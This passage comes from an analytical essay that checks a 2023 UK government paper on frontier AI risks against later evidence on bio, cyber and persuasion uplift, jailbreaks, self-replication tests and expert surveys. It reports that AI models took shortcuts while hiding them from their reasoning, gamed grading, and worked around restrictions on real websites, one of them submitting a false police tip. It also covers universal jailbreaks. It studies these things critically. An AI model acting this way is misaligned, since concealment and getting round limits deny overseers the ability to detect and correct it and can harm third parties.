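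But with only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it by a factor of 2.6. There were also signs that AI helped with intermediate steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 of them, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely benefit at a factor of about 1.4, though no benefit was still possible. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

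The result surprised people who had followed AI test scores. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recalled that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Another possible explanation comes from Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who compared the participants' chats with their lab notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had often given wrong advice at a planning step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had recorded only four people in the AI group as choosing the wrong materials, but the notebooks showed that 27 had used the wrong ones and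 four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded.

That figure may overstate the novices' ability, since the people who planned well were probably also more careful at the bench. Still, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring, because bad advice is a problem that better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose work assumes this threat is serious, but the notebooks are good evidence regardless of who analyses them.

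AISI's tests of the models alone point to the same conclusion. Models overtook biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024 and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher. The biologists scored only 38%, so the best model scored about 61%. Models began to produce feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. But it gives no result for people without a model, which is the same gap that DSIT pointed out. Hong and colleagues could check the effect of heavier use in only one task, and there it did not predict success.

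Even a well-measured uplift is a poor guide to the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a judgement, but it shows why the uplift measured in a trial should not be read as an equal increase in danger.

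Developers have also begun to compare new models with existing ones instead of with no AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared novices' plans made with the new model, Beam, to plans made with Kimi K3, an existing model. This comparison helps a company decide whether one more release adds to the risk. But if every company compares its model with the previous one, each release can look harmless while the total help available keeps rising. Only a comparison with people who have no AI would show that increase.

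Nicole Wheeler's view that specialised biology models were the greater danger in 2023 is still hard to test, because these trials all studied general models. The distinction between the two kinds is becoming less clear, however. Some developers withhold details of specialised tools to limit misuse, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general coding agents can recreate such tools from public information. If they can, withholding details will offer less protection.

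### Cyberattacks

DSIT said frontier AI was "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks", but it also said that the uplift from current models was "limited" and that nobody knew whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It drew on demonstrations by security companies, boasts on hacking forums and reported scams with cloned voices. Its example of a new attack technique, DeepLocker, was demonstrated in 2018, years before the models the paper discusses.

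The models have since become far more capable. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by 2025 the best completed about half. That year AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one task meant for experts with ten years' experience. Most models still failed at long attacks with many stages.

AISI commissioned RAND to test whether this helps unskilled people. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to leading models and asked everyone to attempt three simulated attacks. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technical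 participants by 5. Novices gained most on the opening questions, perhaps because AI taught them the basics or encouraged them to carry on.

Real attackers may behave differently from participants in a trial. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and the centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

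This fits DSIT's forecast that AI would "increase the scale and speed of attacks" much better than its claim about new techniques. "Limited" was a fair description in 2023 but is now out of date. The balance between attack and defence is still uncertain, but the centre's findings make the question more concrete. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all the attacks, the rest will mainly harm organisations that don't take them.

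### Disinformation and persuasion

DSIT conceded that disinformation written by people was already cheap, so, as with the web-search problem, lowering the cost further may change little. It supported its statement that AI was already aiding disinformation campaigns with a New York Times article in which researchers had prompted ChatGPT to write false stories, which tested what the model could do, not whether campaigns were using it. DSIT's source for the claim that messages tailored to one person are more persuasive was a news report of an appearance by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

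The discussion paper also cited two experiments. In one, from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, people recruited online judged whether short news articles were written by a person or a model. For the largest model, they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. DSIT used this to support a remark that AI output was often indistinguishable "even to experts", but the participants were ordinary Americans. The experiment also tested only whether people could spot AI text, not whether the text changed their minds.

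Jakesch and colleagues (2022) tested whether writing with a biased language model changes people's opinions. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a model that researchers had set up to favour one side, and these people were more likely to agree with that side in a survey afterwards. DSIT wrote that all 1,500 had used such a model, but some wrote without one for comparison. DSIT placed the study in its chapter on loss of control because an AI system might gain influence through persuasion as well as hacking.

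DSIT speculated that AI might become better than people at influencing others, and in conversation it now is. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The evidence so far gives less support to the scenario that worried DSIT more, which was hidden and personal manipulation over a long period. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. In their experiment with 3,160 people, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

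Evidence from one policy question and one chatbot isn't conclusive, but the gap is so large that a propagandist's main difficulty may be getting people to argue with a chatbot at all.

### Safeguards, open release and market power

All three kinds of misuse become easier if safeguards fail. DSIT said safeguards were not robust and that a simple prompt could often get round them. AISI has since found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. The effort required has grown, though. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the protections against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Protections are often much weaker for other subjects and in other companies' models, and more capable models are not reliably safer.

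Users' experiences vary just as widely. Nearly 90% of participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information. In the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of them had to follow up three times or more. Refusals slowed people down, which gives some protection against impatient attackers.

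None of this works once a developer has released a model's weights. Anyone can then remove the safety training cheaply, as DSIT warned, and the developer cannot repair the model or see who is using it. Wheeler made the same point to the Science Media Centre, and added that waiting for evidence of harm was not an option with such systems. DSIT also recognised that open release is essential to innovation and to much safety research. The National Cyber Security Centre reports that attackers use open models and resold access, which shows that open release and poor tracking of users have both become practical problems.

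DSIT also feared that a few companies would pull so far ahead that nobody could compete, leaving users with less choice and less control over their data. It quoted a 2023 Anthropic fundraising document, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be impossible to catch. By late 2025, according to AISI, open models were only four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. The market could still become concentrated, because a company can dominate sales with a small technical lead. But a narrower gap weakens the case for fearing a monopoly while worsening another of DSIT's risk factors, because defenders have less time before a dangerous capability is available to anyone without safeguards.

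## Claims based on argument and expert opinion: loss of control

Loss of control, the third category of risk, has never happened, so DSIT could not support it with cases or trends as it had the first two. Instead, it set out an argument and reported what experts thought of it. Some steps of the argument had experimental support in 2023, while others relied on a book, a few essays and an analogy with climate change.

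### Two routes to losing control

On the first route, people give control away. A company lets software make decisions because it is cheaper or better than a person, and competitors have to follow. Users also trust the software more than they should. DSIT cited a Deloitte survey in which 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed its answers were always factually correct. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, putting people back in charge gets more expensive, and society may drift in a direction no developer chose. DSIT compared this to climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people can see it happening.

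DSIT called the systems on this route misaligned, but its examples mix two different faults. A recommendation algorithm that promotes extremist content is doing the wrong task well, whereas a medical program that misdiagnoses patients is bad at its task. Better technology should fix the medical program's fault but may make the algorithm's worse.

On the second route, an AI system actively gains influence. DSIT said the system must be disposed to reduce human control and able to do so despite people's countermeasures. The disposition could come from a bad actor, who might tell a system to preserve itself at all costs, or from a goal that nobody intended. Many goals are easier to reach with more money and computing power and with nobody able to switch the system off. A system that consistently did whatever advanced its goal might therefore seek these things without being told to. DSIT took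 this argument from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

| Step in the argument | What DSIT cited in 2023 |
|---|---|
| People trust AI too much and hand over decisions | Surveys, experiments and reported cases |
| Taking control back becomes too costly | Essays and the climate analogy |
| Training can produce unintended goals | Laboratory experiments, mostly on small systems |
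| Many such goals favour reducing human control | Bostrom's book |
| Future systems may act consistently on their goals | Two theoretical papers |
| Systems could overcome countermeasures | Tests that found early signs of ability, but not enough to be dangerous |

The fifth step was the hardest to assess in 2023, because the agents of the time could barely pursue any goal for an hour.

### Why developers might fail to prevent it

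Several of DSIT's risk factors explain why a company might build such a system by accident. The first is the specification problem. Nobody can write "be helpful and never mislead anyone" as computer code, so developers train a model to score well on a measure derived from people's judgements. The model learns whatever earns a high score. In one experiment DSIT cited, researchers used people's feedback to train a robot hand to grasp a ball, but the hand learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead designed an antenna that picked up signals from its surroundings.

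These experiments are good evidence that training can produce something other than what the developer wanted. They provide little evidence about the later steps, because neither system could reduce people's control over it.

Safety testing might reveal that a model has an unintended goal, but DSIT described such testing as ad hoc. Even a model's developers cannot interpret its weights. Research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models. Developers therefore mostly watched how models responded to test inputs. This is an unreliable way to find an unintended goal, because a model with the wrong goal may behave as intended until it is used in a situation the testers left out.

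Safety standards were still in preparation, and companies had little incentive to improve safety voluntarily. DSIT compared the harm companies cause to others with carbon emissions. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that stops to test may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is standard economics, but the evidence that it was happening in AI was mainly news reports about Microsoft and Google rushing out chatbots.

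The specification problem remains unsolved, though developers now know more about it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on cases resembling a misbehaviour test improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas improved their behaviour even in situations very different from the training cases.

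### Tests of self-replication

DSIT wrote that no AI system could yet survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet without help, but that agents could do some of the relevant tasks. Its source was *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the ARC Evals study that also supplied its examples of agents failing at simple web research. Kinniment and colleagues defined the ability as a combination of earning money, using it to get computing power, installing the model and its scaffold on new machines, and changing strategy when something fails. They did not require a model to steal its own weights, because they meant the definition to cover cases in which somebody had already leaked them.

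The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. Whenever an agent refused an unethical step, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue, because the aim was to measure ability. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the top BBC stories. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, so nine of the 48 runs were completed.

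The failures were often basic. One agent had to use a fake email to obtain the login details of a student who had agreed to this. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and got stuck clicking the wrong button on a web host's site. Another, asked to make sure its own software would always restart, issued a command that would have shut the software down if it had really been running there.

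Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of replicating. The failures support this well, because the researchers had chosen tasks easier than replication. The successes are much weaker evidence of ability, since finding a password in a file is a very small part of surviving on the internet. DSIT's phrase about relevant tasks was therefore accurate but could easily lead readers to overestimate the agents. The researchers also warned that their tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would be able to replicate.

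That warning was justified. In its trends report, AISI found that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It still thought replication was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had not seen a model attempt it spontaneously. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concluded that evidence was growing for the wider set of abilities that could undermine control, but that these abilities were not yet sufficient to do so. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so both assessments may be out of date.

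### Unintended behaviour in 2026

Ability is only half of DSIT's second route. Evidence about disposition now comes from leading models, and some of it from outside the laboratory.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is the same problem as in the robot hand example, but in a far more capable system. It also makes the model harder to evaluate, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out what it is doing. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

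Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

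DSIT's argument requires only a system that pursues its goal past the limits people set, not one that desires power. Claude went past such limits on a small scale when it worked around an obstacle to finish a task. That is much more ordinary than seeking influence for its own sake, which none of this shows. The delay also matters, because people can't correct behaviour they haven't noticed.

### How the paper described the disagreement

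DSIT said that many experts feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of control, but that current systems did not pose a significant risk of it and that it "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The paper mentions human extinction only in its footnotes. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the start-up Aligned AI, therefore summarised it poorly when he told the Science Media Centre that the government had made "the bold claim that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity". He also said that his company had made substantial progress on the problem, so he had a commercial reason to make it sound urgent. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton concluded almost the opposite, that the speech and the report showed attention moving from existential risks to "more real risks".

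DSIT's wording is balanced, but the evidence it cites is stronger for one side than the other. It wrote that "many experts" thought loss of control very unlikely and that "many experts" were concerned about it. The footnote for the first group cites one opinion article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, written for Scientific American by the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute. The article dismissed the danger as a fantasy, but it gives the views of only two people. The footnote for the second group names Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the 2023 statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. More than 100 AI professors signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This is far better evidence of concern, although the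 one-sentence statement does not mention loss of control or say how likely extinction is.

DSIT also claimed that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance within 20 years and did not agree "that it is a concern". Its two sources were an article by the AI critic Gary Marcus and *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced LLMs. The survey had no question about a 20-year timeline. Contrary to DSIT's claim, 58% of those who took a side agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a significant priority for the field.

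DSIT's sentence can be read more generously, because most respondents did not share the gravest concern. Only 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. But some respondents objected that they would have agreed to a milder comparison, so Michael and colleagues considered 36% an underestimate of serious concern. The 327 respondents were also only about 5% of the researchers the survey targeted. DSIT's sentence understated the concern among researchers, whereas Armstrong's summary would suggest that it overstated it.

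### The surveys behind the 2035 forecast

DSIT gave better evidence two footnotes earlier, where it cited three surveys of machine learning researchers for its statement that the median respondent in some surveys thought human-level AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2035. DSIT reported that the surveys had 406, 296 and 734 respondents and response rates of 17% to 20%.

The numbers need some correction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported 352 responses, or 21% of those contacted; the figure of 406 comes from a comparison of respondents' backgrounds. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 people and received 524 responses, but could use forecasts from only 296 people, or 11% of those contacted. AI Impacts counts 738 responses to the third survey, some of them partial.

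The question's wording matters more than the counts. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked most participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The two should arrive at about the same time, but the second group's forecast gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. DSIT's statement about 2035 holds easily under the first wording but narrowly fails under the second.

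These surveys do support the first half of DSIT's claim about "most" researchers. The 2016 and 2019 forecasts gave an even chance of human-level AI by about 2060, well over 20 years away. DSIT left out the surveys' findings on risk. The median respondent gave a 5% chance in 2016, and a 2% chance in 2019, that such AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. Nearly half of the 2016 respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on AI risk, and 12% wanted less. These figures would have been far more informative than "many experts" on each side, and the last one directly supports DSIT's call for research.

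### What newer surveys add

Researchers' timelines shortened soon afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the even-chance date in a 2023 survey at 2047. In the same survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. In response to critics, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the survey used four versions of the question, three with a median answer of 5% and one with a median of 10%.

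A stable answer is not necessarily accurate. Experts have no track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, and people who are optimistic about the field's potential may be more likely to take part. Selection can greatly affect the results. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question beforehand.

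Researchers can appear much less concerned when a survey asks what worries them most. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe, because someone who holds that estimate may still worry more about harm that is already happening.

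Experts seem more alarmed in 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who reviewed DSIT's paper and co-wrote the self-replication study, as seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society to others.

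The Forecasting Research Institute took a more useful approach in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel to forecast harms under particular scenarios for AI progress, which helps to distinguish the risk of rapid progress from other risks. It also asked about events that are easier to check, such as a major government restricting the release of a model. Checking forecasts like these could eventually show whose judgement deserves trust.

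### Whether to wait for proof

Bender and Hanna argued that LLMs produce fluent text without understanding it, that much AI research comes from companies whose claims outsiders cannot test, and that talk of extinction distracts regulators from wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination. Their first point is less convincing now that models prove theorems nobody had proved before. The second is still reasonable, since much of the evidence about models' misbehaviour in 2026 comes from Google and Anthropic. But a company gains little by admitting that its model sent false information to the police, so this evidence is more credible than a company's boasts about its models' intelligence.

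The sceptics' better argument does not depend on what models understand. Experiments show systems exploiting flawed instructions and getting round restrictions, but the claim that a future system would seek lasting power and defeat every countermeasure is still an inference about machines that nobody has built, and the countermeasures will improve too. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that policymakers have often deferred to an overlapping community of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. Their public debate over whether AGI will be a disaster or a blessing can hide the more basic question of whether it will transform society at all.

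Nicole Wheeler answered this kind of scepticism by repeating her point about open models, that it is too dangerous to wait for evidence of harm. She told the Science Media Centre that safeguards had to be in place "well before we approach certainty that superintelligence is around the corner". Her reply is strongest where harm is permanent. A government can ban a hiring system after discovering that it discriminates, but it could not reverse a permanent loss of control. On its own, though, her reply gives no way to decide how much precaution is warranted, and somebody could use it to justify almost any restriction.

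Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds took a position between the two. He thought existential risks were "certainly not imminent" but wanted negotiations on regulation to start at once, because global agreements are hard to reach. Research, testing and negotiation require so little sacrifice that they are justified even if an existential catastrophe is unlikely. Stopping frontier development would require far more, so the case for it depends much more on how likely a catastrophe is, and the experts cannot agree on that.
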